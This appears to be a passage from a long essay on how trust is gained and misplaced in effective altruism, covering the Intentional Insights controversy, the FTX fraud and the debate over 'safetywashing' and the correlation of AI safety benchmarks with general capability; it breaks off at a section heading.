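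The five named authors also included Oliver Habryka, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy. They disclosed their jobs, donations and marriages, and said that none of them was writing for an employer. They withdrew three accusations that had come up on Facebook. One was that the steady growth in Tsipursky's Twitter following looked artificial, but the tracking website had probably filled in missing days with a straight line. They had also hoped to recommend a course of action, but could not agree on one, so they published only the evidence.

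One reader estimated that the episode, including the Facebook argument, had taken hundreds of hours and around 100,000 words. Shulman was frustrated at losing so much time he could have spent on valuable work. Another commenter worked out that a hundred such cases might take 10,000 hours, and that newcomers would then have to read a hundred long posts to learn whom not to trust.

Tsipursky thought the exercise was a waste that had driven people away from EA. He also complained that the authors had published private correspondence, because they had quoted Hutchinson's email to him. Shulman answered that they had quoted only her own words, with her permission. Tsipursky had a better point about Habryka's claim that Tsipursky had made the experience of almost everyone in EA significantly worse. Habryka apologised for exaggerating, lowered his estimate and bet Shulman that at least seven out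 of ten active members of the EA Facebook group would report a negative effect. Six did, and Habryka paid Shulman $10.

### A small target with public records

One commenter pointed out that only a little over nine months separated Tsipursky's first EA Forum post from Kaufman's Facebook post, though some others thought it had taken two years to confront him. Nine months is still slow, since Kaufman had questioned the Facebook likes in February and several people had spoken to Tsipursky in private.

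A commenter suggested that the delay came from how Tsipursky responded to criticism. He thanked his critics and said he had "updated", the rationalist word for changing one's mind in response to evidence. People who had heard this several times became blunt with him, which made them look unreasonable to anyone hearing it for the first time. Kaufman's post showed these critics that others shared their doubts. As with the funders earlier, one public judgement made it much easier for other people to act on their own evidence.

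LessWrong users remember distrusting Tsipursky from early on, and some have wondered whether he had more success in EA at large. Some evidence suggests he did. Giving What We Can published an article by him in December 2015, The Life You Can Save ran his posts, and two or three people at EA Global considered giving him sums of at least $1,000. Shulman had the impression that some donors to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs rationality workshops, were more open to Tsipursky's requests because he seemed aligned with it and with EA. But a guest article is a weak endorsement, and Kaufman had doubts in February, before LessWrong users caught the undisclosed contractors. The two communities may have differed more in how much Tsipursky could gain from them than in how quickly they noticed problems.

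Criticising the organisation carried little risk because it was small. Tsipursky said he and his wife paid for most of its budget, so nobody who spoke up risked losing a grant or a job. He did mention its media influence and asked what would have happened if the affair had turned him against EA. He said he would not act on that feeling, but Lewis took the remark as a veiled threat. Even so, critics had much less to fear from him than from a major donor.

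Public records mattered more for proving the charges. The critics could look up reviews, comments, follower lists and old versions of documents without inside access. When they asked Tsipursky for book sales, contractors' names and details of the contractors' pay, he supplied them, which someone with more to hide might have refused to do. The same methods would have revealed little about FTX, whose accounts were private. Intentional Insights was both small and open, so the case does not show how well volunteers would do at checking a large organisation with open records or a small one with closed records.

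### The Centre's response and the panel

Two days after the letter, MacAskill (2016) announced in *Setting Community Norms and Values* that the Centre for Effective Altruism wanted no association with Intentional Insights. The Centre would not let the organisation use its logos or speak at its conferences, and would encourage local groups not to host it. Moderators of the main EA Facebook group also stopped accepting the organisation's content. Within four days of MacAskill's post, Tsipursky removed the references to the Centre and Giving What We Can from his documents. He had not done so after Hutchinson's private request in May.

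The Centre had also considered banning him from the EA Forum for three months. MacAskill thought his conduct easily warranted a ban, but that neither the Centre nor anyone else had the legitimacy to impose one on a forum that belonged to the community. MacAskill expected more such cases as EA grew. People had already used EA's name to solicit "donations" to a company that could not become a non-profit, and someone had threatened another member with violence for not supporting their organisation. He proposed guiding principles and a community panel that would assess serious violations and recommend responses. Commenters disagreed over whether a panel would settle disputes or create new ones.

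The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing CEA's guiding principles*, published in March 2017, contained a much weaker version of MacAskill's original proposal. The principles included a commitment to honesty and trustworthiness, and other organisations could endorse them, but nobody would enforce them. The panel's four members, including Zabel, would advise the Centre on its own controversial decisions, such as changes to the Giving What We Can pledge. MacAskill acknowledged that this was "quite different" from what he had first proposed. He had toned it down because people worried about concentrating influence, provoking endless disputes and letting one body define what counted as EA. One of the letter's contributors preferred the modest version, but another commenter objected that the next case would again depend on individuals willing to speak up.

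## FTX: a donor whose reputation the movement helped to make

Sam Bankman-Fried was much harder to check than Gleb Tsipursky, and by 2022 he was one of the movement's largest donors. He started the trading firm Alameda Research in late 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and he is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. Effective altruists were his first investors and staff, and they later helped build his reputation for honesty. Some had distrusted him since 2018, but hardly any said so in public.

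### Alameda's first money and staff

MacAskill introduced Bankman-Fried to EA in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was a third-year student at MIT. MacAskill told him about "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income, and suggested an internship at the trading firm Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried went to work. Bankman-Fried later worked briefly as director of business development at the Centre for Effective Altruism, then founded Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay and other effective altruists only months after the Centre had published its guiding principles.

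Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided a good part of Alameda's initial $50 million. Nishad Singh, an early employee, recalled that the staff and funding all came from EA at first. Alameda had no track record, so investors and recruits had to judge it by what they knew of its founder, and much of that came through the movement. At this stage, nearly all the credibility passed from EA to him.

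The firm's best-known early trade depended on the same trust. Bitcoin cost more in Japan than elsewhere, so anyone who could buy it abroad, sell it in Japan and get the money out made a profit each time. Doing this at scale required a Japanese company and people willing to handle large sums for each other. Alameda found those people among effective altruists, many of whom did not know one another personally.

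Bankman-Fried's admirers later described the Japanese trade as the origin of his fortune. Naia Bouscal, who worked at Alameda, remembered it differently in the comments on a statement by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, who had run FTX's main grantmaking fund. Bouscal guessed that the trade had made between $10 million and $30 million, but said that bad trades and mismanagement had used up almost all of it within months. A similar trade in Korea, also part of the story, never worked because the country's capital controls prevented it. If Bouscal is right, Bankman-Fried's results in early 2018 already didn't justify his reputation as a brilliant trader.

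### The walkout of 2018

About half of Alameda's staff left in April 2018. Mac Aulay, who was among them, later said they left partly because of "concerns over risk management and business ethics". As Bouscal understood it, senior staff had offered to buy Bankman-Fried out, but he refused and bought them out instead. He could do this on terms that favored him because he was the firm's only legal owner. Bouscal had been promised a share verbally and thought "backstabbing" was a fair description of how Bankman-Fried had obtained sole ownership.

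The fullest list of complaints came from Kerry Vaughan, the former Centre for Effective Altruism employee whose Skype call Tsipursky had publicised. He wrote in November 2022 that friends of his among the leavers had described extreme risks, large losses, weak safeguards on moving money, and no clear separation between investors' money and Alameda's own. The last complaint stands out because a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of misusing other people's money.

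Vaughan's list was second-hand, and he published it only after FTX had failed. By then he worked for a group on poor terms with much of the movement, and some readers thought he held a grudge. One person who had left Alameda in 2018 called his summary inaccurate, although they agreed with him about the appetite for risk. They had many other criticisms of Bankman-Fried but saw "no elaborate conspiracy".

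The people who left also disagreed about whether they were free to talk. Bouscal never signed a severance agreement, partly because Bouscal believed it barred criticism of the firm. Two others, one of whom had helped to negotiate the agreements, said theirs had no such clause. Some people may have kept quiet because they had heard of such a clause, about as much as if it had been real.

Bankman-Fried kept his standing in the movement after the walkout. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*, published in the week after FTX's bankruptcy, revealed that people in EA had discussed his conduct at the time. Trustees reportedly considered allegations of unethical business practices and took no action. He was on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism until 2019, and the Centre has not explained why he left. To an outsider, a seat on that board would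 have looked like an endorsement of his character by people who knew him well, although some of those people had heard allegations against him.

### FTX and the Future Fund

Some of the staff who stayed at Alameda later built FTX, which became the second-largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world. Effective altruists mattered less to its finances than they had to Alameda's. Its biggest early investor seems to have been Binance, a rival exchange, and firms such as Sequoia, BlackRock and Temasek later invested about $2 billion in total.

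At this point the movement mainly contributed people whom others trusted. Nick Beckstead, a moral philosopher, became chief executive of the new FTX Foundation in November 2021. In February 2022 the foundation opened the Future Fund, which supported work on humanity's long-term future, and MacAskill joined as an adviser. The fund gave away more than $160 million in under nine months, including more than $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill.

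Bankman-Fried and the movement now lent each other credibility. A grant from the Future Fund raised a small organisation's standing as well as its budget. Bankman-Fried could point to the respected philosophers who had chosen to work for him, and anyone who knew their reputation for care might assume that they had examined his business first. It is unclear how closely they did. The Centre for Effective Altruism had introduced a process for checking donors in February 2021, after prosecutors charged another cryptocurrency donor, but running a donor's foundation is a bigger commitment than accepting a donation.

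Sometimes the endorsement was explicit. When Elon Musk was preparing to buy Twitter in 2022, MacAskill messaged him to suggest Bankman-Fried as a partner. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied, and added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to humanity's long-run future. MacAskill cited their shared goals but gave no evidence about whether Bankman-Fried kept his promises or had his accounts in order.

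Others presented Bankman-Fried's philanthropy as a reason to trust the exchange. A profile that Sequoia commissioned and later withdrew described ethical behaviour as FTX's competitive advantage. Its writer contrasted him with the libertarians who dominated the industry and concluded, "I know who I'd rather trust my money with". An FTX billboard showed his face beside a line about using crypto to do good for the world. Admirers repeated that he drove a Toyota Corolla and slept on a beanbag. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained privately to some of them that Bankman-Fried was living in one of the most lavish properties in the Bahamas.

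EA was only one source of Bankman-Fried's good reputation. FTX advertised during the Super Bowl and had endorsements from the quarterback Tom Brady and the comedian Larry David, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). Bankman-Fried was also a major donor to the Democratic Party, and Musk's banker mentioned this twice when recommending him. Many customers used FTX because they liked the app or wanted to trade with borrowed money. No one can say how many deposits the movement's approval brought in, but it probably helped most with investors and journalists, who were interested in his motives.

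### What people knew before the collapse

The most serious account of early warnings is TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023. It reported that at least three people had cautioned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, citing emails and four people familiar with the conversations. It also reported that Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had heard about Bankman-Fried's conduct. TIME's sources said that MacAskill and Beckstead were told repeatedly that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, had been caught lying, refused to adopt standard business practices and had inappropriate sexual relationships with subordinates.

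Karnofsky did not respond to TIME's questions. Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, declined to comment while an outside investigation was under way, and Bankman-Fried declined through his lawyer. MacAskill had already said in November 2022 that he had trusted Bankman-Fried and that, if Bankman-Fried had lied and misused customers' money, "he betrayed me".

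In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a former Alameda employee restated TIME's reasoning more precisely in order to answer it. The employee pointed out that everyone who walked out in 2018 left before FTX existed, so they could not have seen money moving improperly from the exchange to Alameda. The argument against EA's leaders must therefore be that what those employees knew about Bankman-Fried's character was warning enough. Most difficult bosses do not commit fraud on that scale, so this knowledge was not enough to predict it, but it was a good reason not to vouch for him, or at least to look at his accounts before running his foundation.

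People heard very different things about Bankman-Fried depending on whom they asked. One person who asked EA's leaders in 2021 learned only that Alameda had gone through a difficult split and that those who left felt cheated. He heard nothing about broken agreements or poor financial controls, and tentatively concluded that Bankman-Fried kept his word. But Habryka said that almost everyone he spoke to had told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied far more, and more strategically, than most people. Nobody he spoke to expected large-scale fraud.

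Habryka's sources were visibly afraid of retaliation and gave him details only if he promised to keep them confidential. Another person who distrusted Bankman-Fried early on warned others privately but thought a public warning would come close to slander, and feared making a permanent enemy. "SBF was powerful and influential," this person wrote. "EA didn't really have power over him." Someone who wanted to question him about his honesty in a public debate in early 2022 said some EA leaders had asked for it not to happen because it might reflect badly on the movement.

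As a result, a newcomer in 2022 could easily find a dozen respected people who publicly admired Bankman-Fried, but would have needed the right friends to find anyone who didn't, because the doubts were mostly private. Habryka thought most of the promotion came from organisations in Britain, with which he had little contact and a tense relationship. In the Tsipursky case, a single Facebook post had shown scattered critics that others agreed with them, but nobody wrote a similar post about Bankman-Fried while it could still have helped.

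There were some public warnings, though none predicted the theft. Peter Wildeford, a researcher and forecaster, raised the risk to the movement's reputation about six months before the collapse. Anyone could also have worked out from published figures that Bankman-Fried's fortune made up a very large share of the wealth committed to EA, so anything that ruined him would hurt hundreds of projects at once.

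On 1 September 2022, an author under the pen name Sven Rone posted an essay on the EA Forum about EA's conflicts of interest, as an entry in a contest for criticism of the movement. A user then posted a scathing comment about FTX's early ties to Binance, but deleted it after others voted it down. In November, people returned to the episode and argued about how badly it reflected on the Forum. Some recalled that the comment's score had settled around zero, which would suggest indifference more than hostility. Others were more troubled that the user had deleted a comment he still believed, although nobody had given him a reason to think it was wrong.

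Even a reader who took all this seriously might not have expected customers to lose their deposits. In early 2022, about 40 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave FTX a 1% chance of defaulting on any customer funds that year.

### A critic who took the money

Habryka is one of the sharpest critics of how EA handled Bankman-Fried. Yet Lightcone, the organisation he runs, accepted a grant from the FTX Future Fund when he already believed that Bankman-Fried was dishonest. Lightcone later settled with FTX's bankruptcy estate.

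He explained his reasons in the discussion under the statement by Beckstead and colleagues. His policy was to accept money from people he considered immoral, as long as they gave it openly and willingly. He preferred taking it from Bankman-Fried rather than Open Philanthropy, because this left the better funders with more to spend elsewhere. He also expected FTX's money to come with fewer constraints. But he didn't want a longer entanglement, and when Lightcone needed a loan to buy property, he encouraged his colleagues to use a different lender.

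This policy requires separating money from reputation, which is hard in practice. A well-known organisation's name on a list of grantees helps the donor, whatever the organisation's director thinks in private. One reader suggested that recipients should announce their reservations on the day they accept a grant. Accepting the money would then no longer look like an endorsement, and a donor who withdrew it in response would reveal something about himself. The same reader pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had often criticised Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, without apparent harm. This is easiest with a donor who tolerates criticism, but people described Bankman-Fried as vindictive.

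Habryka's claim to have distrusted Bankman-Fried all along flatters him, and he made it after the collapse. But he also volunteered the unflattering detail that he had messaged only a few people and had never spoken out widely. Others in the same discussion also described private warnings.

### The collapse and the criminal case

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported on a leaked copy of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy later that month. Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, told her staff that she, Bankman-Fried and two other executives had known about the decision to send customers' funds to Alameda.

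The Future Fund's team resigned before the full extent of FTX's problems was known. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business funding their grants, and that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. Semafor reported that John J. Ray III, who took over FTX in bankruptcy and had earlier helped to wind up Enron, said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Supervisors had approved payments by replying to chat messages with emojis, and many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. Asking FTX in 2021 for the minutes of its last three board meetings might have revealed some of these failures.

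A federal jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts in 2023, and three of his former deputies pleaded guilty and testified against him. He admitted making mistakes but denied stealing. At sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. He also found that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand.

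Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued on appeal that Kaplan should have let him show the jury evidence that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone in time. In June 2026 three appeal judges unanimously rejected this argument. They relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2025 that someone can commit wire fraud without intending to cause the victim a net loss. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*, Judge Barrington Parker wrote for the panel that the fraud was complete once Bankman-Fried had moved customers' deposits to Alameda, even if he sincerely expected to pay them back.

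The judges also wrote that he had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank", spending customers' money on property, political contributions and investments while he assured customers and regulators that deposits were safe. The political contributions fit the pattern of buying credibility with borrowed funds, because they helped get officials and bankers to take him seriously.

Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court on 10 September 2026 to review the decision, according to *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* (Varona, 2026). He argues that prosecutors could suggest huge losses to the jury while the judge stopped him from answering, and that customers have since got their money back with substantial interest. He also argues that an order to forfeit $11 billion breaks the constitutional ban on excessive fines. The Court should decide later this year whether to take the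 case, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (The Block, 2026). He has also applied to President Trump for a pardon. If both attempts fail, he could leave prison in 2044.

### The investigation commissioned by Effective Ventures

In December 2022, a month after the collapse, Effective Ventures hired Mintz, an American law firm, to investigate whether anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Mintz found that nobody had.

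The finding is plausible. Bankman-Fried hid the transfers from investors and regulators, and grantmakers and charity trustees had no obvious way to see them. Even the witnesses who disliked him most said they had not expected anything on this scale.

But the dispute within EA was mostly about whether people had reason to distrust Bankman-Fried, rather than whether they knew about the fraud. A trustee could have heard in 2018 that he lied to his colleagues, praised him in public in 2022, and still not have known that customers' money was missing. Mintz's finding would clear that trustee of any part in the crime, but it would not show that the praise was reasonable. When Bankman-Fried went to prison, some members were still asking for a wider review of how the movement had helped him gain the trust he abused.

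### Did effective altruism cause FTX?

Josh Morrison, who has organised campaigns on kidney donation and medical trials, made the broadest charge. He argued on the EA Forum that institutional EA was probably a "but-for" cause of FTX, meaning that FTX would not have existed without it. If so, the movement may have led to about $8 billion in losses, a large harm to weigh against the good it has done. Morrison thought there was at least a 10% chance that efforts to build the EA community had done more harm than good, though he did not conclude that they had. He thought funders should stop assuming such work was worth paying for.

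This argument is stronger for some stages of the story than for others. Bankman-Fried might well have gone into finance without MacAskill, since he was a physics student who liked mathematics at a university that produces many traders. He had also defended a strict form of utilitarianism on his blog in 2012, the year before they met. Alameda is much harder to imagine without EA, because its founders, its early money and the strangers who trusted each other with the Japanese trade came from the movement. By the time the Future Fund opened in 2022, FTX was already a multibillion-dollar company with a famous founder, and it would have existed without the fund.

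EA therefore contributed most to FTX's creation in 2017, when it had little reason to suspect Bankman-Fried. By 2021 it had much better reasons to suspect him, but its support made less difference to whether the company existed. A but-for cause, something without which FTX would not have existed, may involve no fault. The high price of bitcoin in Japan was probably one too. The later decisions deserve the most criticism, and they may have increased the number of victims without creating the scheme.

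Other causes probably mattered more to the fraud itself. FTX operated offshore in an industry with little regulation, and no government guaranteed its customers' deposits. A licensed exchange with competent auditors would have found it much harder to lend those deposits to its founder's hedge fund, no matter how many people admired him.

Morrison's figure is also open to question. If customers have recovered their deposits with interest, as Bankman-Fried claims, the lasting loss is smaller than $8 billion. But Kaplan refused to give Bankman-Fried credit for possible repayments at sentencing, and people who lost access to their savings were harmed even if they eventually got the money back.

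Many effective altruists replied that professional investors had missed the fraud too. Sequoia and the other funds had far more access to FTX's books than any charity did, and about $2 billion at stake. One commenter on *A personal statement on FTX* thought it very unfair to expect people who received or advised on grants to do better than the market with less information. Another answered that MacAskill and the Future Fund's advisers knew firsthand what Bankman-Fried was like and how the company's leaders got along, which an investor would not have known.

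The second commenter has a good point about the leaders, and the first is right about almost everyone else. A researcher with a one-year grant could not have audited an exchange, but someone who had known Bankman-Fried for years, had heard from the people who left Alameda and was about to vouch for him could have asked those people for details. Investors also had less reason than the movement to worry about a single fraud, because a venture fund expects many of its investments to fail and can recover its losses from one great success. A movement cannot offset a scandal that way. FTX's fundraising success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because investors who distrusted the company mostly stayed away and had no reason to publish their doubts.

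Scott Alexander has warned against drawing large lessons from one dramatic event. People who already expected an occasional disaster should not change their minds much when one happens. Suppose someone thought before 2022 that either 2% or 10% of very large donors were serious frauds, and found both figures equally likely. Her best estimate was 6%, and one proven fraud should raise it to about 8.7%. Suppose someone else was 99% sure that the figure was 0.1% and gave the remaining 1% to the possibility that it was 10%. His best estimate was 0.2%, and the same event should raise it to about 5%.

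Alexander's advice is therefore good for people who had allowed for the possibility of fraud. Those who had hardly considered it, perhaps because the donor shared their values, should change their minds a great deal. The calculation also covers only how common fraud is. FTX also showed, for instance, that serious private doubts about a donor could circulate for four years without reaching most of the people who relied on him, which is worth knowing even if the next donor is honest.

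### MacAskill's account and the question of character

MacAskill said little in public about FTX between late 2022 and the spring of 2024. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, posted that April, he wrote that he had drafted a blog post soon after the collapse and had been inclined to give interviews, but that his lawyers strongly opposed it for reasons he did not fully understand. He had also misjudged how long everything would take. He still felt "pretty clueless" about what he and others should have said, and when.

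MacAskill discussed the causes at greater length with Spencer Greenberg in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024). He drew on *Why They Do It*, Eugene Soltes's study of white-collar criminals. In his summary, the typical fraudster is a successful and admired person who doesn't weigh the chances of punishment or think of what he is doing as fraud. MacAskill concluded that asking whether someone is a bad person is less useful than asking who oversees him, what feedback he gets and what his incentives are.

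Several people disagreed in the comments on Greenberg's forum post about the episode, *What should the EA community learn from the FTX / SBF disaster?* (spencerg, 2024). Ryan Carey accepted that Soltes might be right about fraud in general but thought this case looked different. Bankman-Fried's co-defendants had said they knew they were misusing customers' assets and that it was wrong. Bankman-Fried himself had written that "my empathy is fake, my feelings are fake". In a May 2012 discussion of utilitarianism, he had also considered stealing from people who would spend the money less well than he could, and the objection he gave was that he might end up in jail.

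He wrote that comment before he met MacAskill, so EA did not give him the idea that rules against stealing hold only because of their consequences. EA may have given him a cause that seemed important enough to apply the idea to. Bouscal, who worked closely with him, did not blame EA for his character and suspected that he had always cared more about power than about doing good, but asked readers to give this guess hardly any weight.

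Carey and MacAskill agreed that Bankman-Fried probably never calculated the costs and benefits in detail. Kaplan came closer to the explanation they rejected when he said at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried had known he was doing wrong and had made "a very bad bet" that nobody would catch him. Another commenter, Jason, noted that a better calculation might not have kept Bankman-Fried honest either. An exchange that secretly invested 40% of its customers' assets in ordinary shares and bonds could survive almost any rush of withdrawals, so a careful but amoral founder might choose a smaller fraud over none. Somebody else thought Jason underestimated how quickly a loss of confidence can spread. Jason concluded that a person handling other people's money needs to treat some acts as simply forbidden.

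David Althaus objected to treating character and governance as alternatives. He argued that someone who can take customers' money without seeing it as wrong has a serious character defect, even if he sincerely believes in his cause. An organisation needs good oversight, and the people who run it also need some ability to judge whom they are dealing with. MacAskill's remedy would have been hard to apply at FTX anyway, because Bankman-Fried controlled the company and nobody in EA could have forced a working board on him, though people in EA could have refused to work for him until he had one.

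## Safetywashing in research: the word, and a test of safety benchmarks

Bankman-Fried gained trust through people who worked for him or vouched for him. A company or researcher can also gain credibility from the AI safety community without anyone's help, by describing their work as safety work. This is called safetywashing, and people who use this recent term disagree about whether the term implies dishonesty. Most such descriptions are hard to check. It is easier to check the common claim that a model is safer because it scores higher on a safety benchmark, which is a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

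### Where the word came from

Adam Scholl introduced the word to LessWrong in July 2022, in the short post *Safetywashing*. He compared it to greenwashing, in which companies make themselves or their products look better for the environment than they are. The oil company Chevron owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California, and Scholl wrote that it spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. He acknowledged that his account came from a book hostile to Chevron, and he had confirmed only that the preserve and the advertisements exist.

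Greenwashing can do some good. Scholl guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse towels help the environment slightly, and he was sure some of the people who put them up care about it. But he suspected hotels would care less about wasted water if their utility bills were lower.

Scholl expected the same thing to happen in AI alignment. The field was attracting more money, attention and people every year, so more people had a reason to present their projects as better for alignment than they were. His example was a new company that planned to train AI models to use every API (an interface through which programs give each other instructions) in the world, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the company's argument, the work would collect feedback about what people want, and people often want AI systems to act more easily in the physical world.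 He guessed that the project would do harm, but he had read only the company's website and said he might be missing something.

One reader replied that people in AI ethics were already talking about "safety-washing" in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack. Scholl had searched LessWrong and Google before he wrote the post and had not found much. Both could easily be true, since anyone who knows the word "greenwashing" could invent "safety-washing". The word has lasted, and LessWrong posts were still linking to Scholl's post in March 2026.

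In January 2023 an EA Forum user, who had drafted a similar post before finding Scholl's, listed four harms of safetywashing. It confuses people about what would make AI safer, and it leads well-meaning people to work for harmful projects or give them money. It also makes people feel safer than they are, so they prepare less. Finally, a company that can win approval with a label has less reason to pay for actual safety. The post's examples included a company that chooses the approach to safety that suits it best, and one that features its safety team in the media but gives the team little power.

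People can also mislead themselves. One of Scholl's readers had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and admitted that their idea of how the work would lead to safe AI was strained. This reader thought most people they met in AI policy were making the same mistake, and that many justified their work by its indirect benefits, such as building the field or gaining influence. Someone else defended indirect benefits by citing a billionaire who was funding AI safety research after starting a cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, which collapsed that November.

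### Does it count if you mean it?

In a LessWrong discussion of safety research at AI companies, one critic defined safetywashing as research that the employer's financial and reputational interests have skewed, so that its mistakes tend to help the company, or research that those interests explain better than a neutral concern about risk does. Research can fit this definition even if the researchers are entirely sincere. The critic was answering another participant, who was surprised by the critic's use of the word and asked whether it meant useless or harmful safety work by people who would have done better outside the company.

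Somebody then half-jokingly suggested "safetywishing", to make it clear that the problem is usually accidental. They thought people stop listening when they feel accused. Their example was someone who knocks a stranger's lunch to the floor on a crowded train, and who will respond better to "you smashed their food" than to being told they must be held accountable. A critic replied that people are really resisting responsibility, which they can have without bad intent. A scientist whose research helps a tobacco company look respectable, the critic argued, is responsible for that even if they have persuaded themselves that it is fine.

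These two were partly answering different questions, since one asked how to persuade researchers and the other asked whom to blame. The critic's definition is compatible with either answer, but applying it takes a lot of evidence. Honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the employer. If ten unrelated mistakes all helped it, chance would be a poor explanation, because ten coin tosses all come up heads only about once in a thousand tries. A single paper with one or two debatable choices shows almost nothing about the employer's influence.

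A reader on the EA Forum worried instead that people could use "safetywashing" against anyone whose approach they dislike. Anyone can in principle measure a company's carbon emissions, the reader argued, but nobody knows the right way to make AI safe. The reader described a researcher who takes the dangers of AI seriously, including deaths from faulty weapons or medical diagnoses, but finds the arguments about human extinction weak and works on existing systems. The reader shared this researcher's views and thought such a person could honestly claim to work on AI safety.

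The EA Forum user who had listed the harms did not want to give anyone a way to attack others, and replied by distinguishing three people who all try to make a model less sexist. The first sees this as practice for controlling more powerful systems, and the second thinks sexism is bad. The third finds the harder safety problems too difficult, so works on sexism instead and calls the result "AI safety". Only the third is likely to mislead anyone. The user's post had also suggested saying "existential safety" when that is what people mean, and the reader liked the idea. This would help, because a company's claim to reduce the risk of extinction is specific enough for others to dispute.

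Another commenter thought that existential risk researchers need not worry much about safetywashing, because most people find the subject strange and a company that wants goodwill can win it more easily with other kinds of safety work. Someone replied that the people who do care about existential risk include influential figures and talented machine learning researchers, so companies such as Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI might gain from appearing to share their concern. The first argument is persuasive about advertising to the public, but the reply is better about hiring, since many strong applicants now compete for places in safety research and a company may need only a few hundred of them.

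### A questionnaire for authors

Dan Hendrycks, who directs research at the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues had already proposed a remedy called the "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire for researchers who claim that a paper reduces existential risk. They must explain how, and give evidence that the paper does more than advance AI capabilities. The group began to include the sheets in its own papers.

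One LessWrong user compared this with the ethics forms that psychology students fill in before running a study. Most students did what they had already planned, then bent the form to fit just before the deadline. The user's example was the sheet in one of the group's own papers, on using machine learning to forecast world events. The safety benefit given there was that better forecasts would help political leaders cope with the turbulence AI might cause. The user had spent about two years building a platform where top forecasters answered questions about AI, and had stopped because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment. Researchers could claim a benefit that remote for almost any AI paper. The user feared that frequent use of the sheets would teach researchers to make safety claims when they had nothing to say about safety.

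An employee of Hendrycks answered that authors already make such claims to funders and colleagues, and can change them to suit the listener. The employee argued that a written answer stays the same and gives critics something definite to attack, as the user had just shown with the forecasting paper. The employee agreed that requiring a sheet at every conference would be worrying, and preferred to ask for one only from authors who claim to work on safety or want safety funding.

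That restriction answers most of the objection, since these authors are making safety claims anyway. But somebody has to read the answers and challenge the weak ones. If funders only check that the form is complete, filling it in becomes another way to gain unearned credibility.

The questionnaire also relies on verbal arguments, which Hendrycks and his co-authors soon came to distrust. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), a paper with the same title as Scholl's post, sets out plausible arguments for and against several areas of safety research. For example, truthful AI could counter propaganda, but "truthfulness" might just be another word for accuracy, which every developer already wants. The researchers thought such arguments could not settle whether a safety benchmark measures anything distinct from general ability, so they tested this empirically.

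### Scoring models on capability

Ren and colleagues first needed a single capability score for each model. They tested models on twelve standard capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The test included 27 base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions. They then rescaled the benchmark scores so that all twelve had the same average and spread.

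They combined the results by principal component analysis, which represents each model as a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out. Models that do well on one capability test usually do well on the rest, so this direction runs roughly from weak models to strong ones, and a model's position along it is its capabilities score. Among the chat models listed in the paper, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56. This single direction accounted for 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models.

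This method gives more weight to the benchmarks that separate the models best, while a simple average would treat them all equally. One co-author suspected that averaging would produce very similar results.

The last step was to check whether each safety benchmark ranks the models in the same order as the capabilities score. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With n models and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks.

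Suppose five models take two safety tests, and rank 5 is the best.

| Capability rank | Rank on test A | Squared difference | Rank on test B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Sum | | 2 | | 26 |

For test A, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/120, or 0.9. A developer could expect a higher score on this test just by building a more capable model. For test B, it is 1 − (6 × 26)/120, or −0.3, so a more capable model would, if anything, score slightly lower. Five models are too few for a real study, because a test unrelated to capability would reach 0.9 or more by chance about 4% of the time.

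Ren and colleagues also compared safety scores with the amount of computing power used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. The results were usually similar. Among base models, the correlation between computing power and capability was about 0.96.

### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

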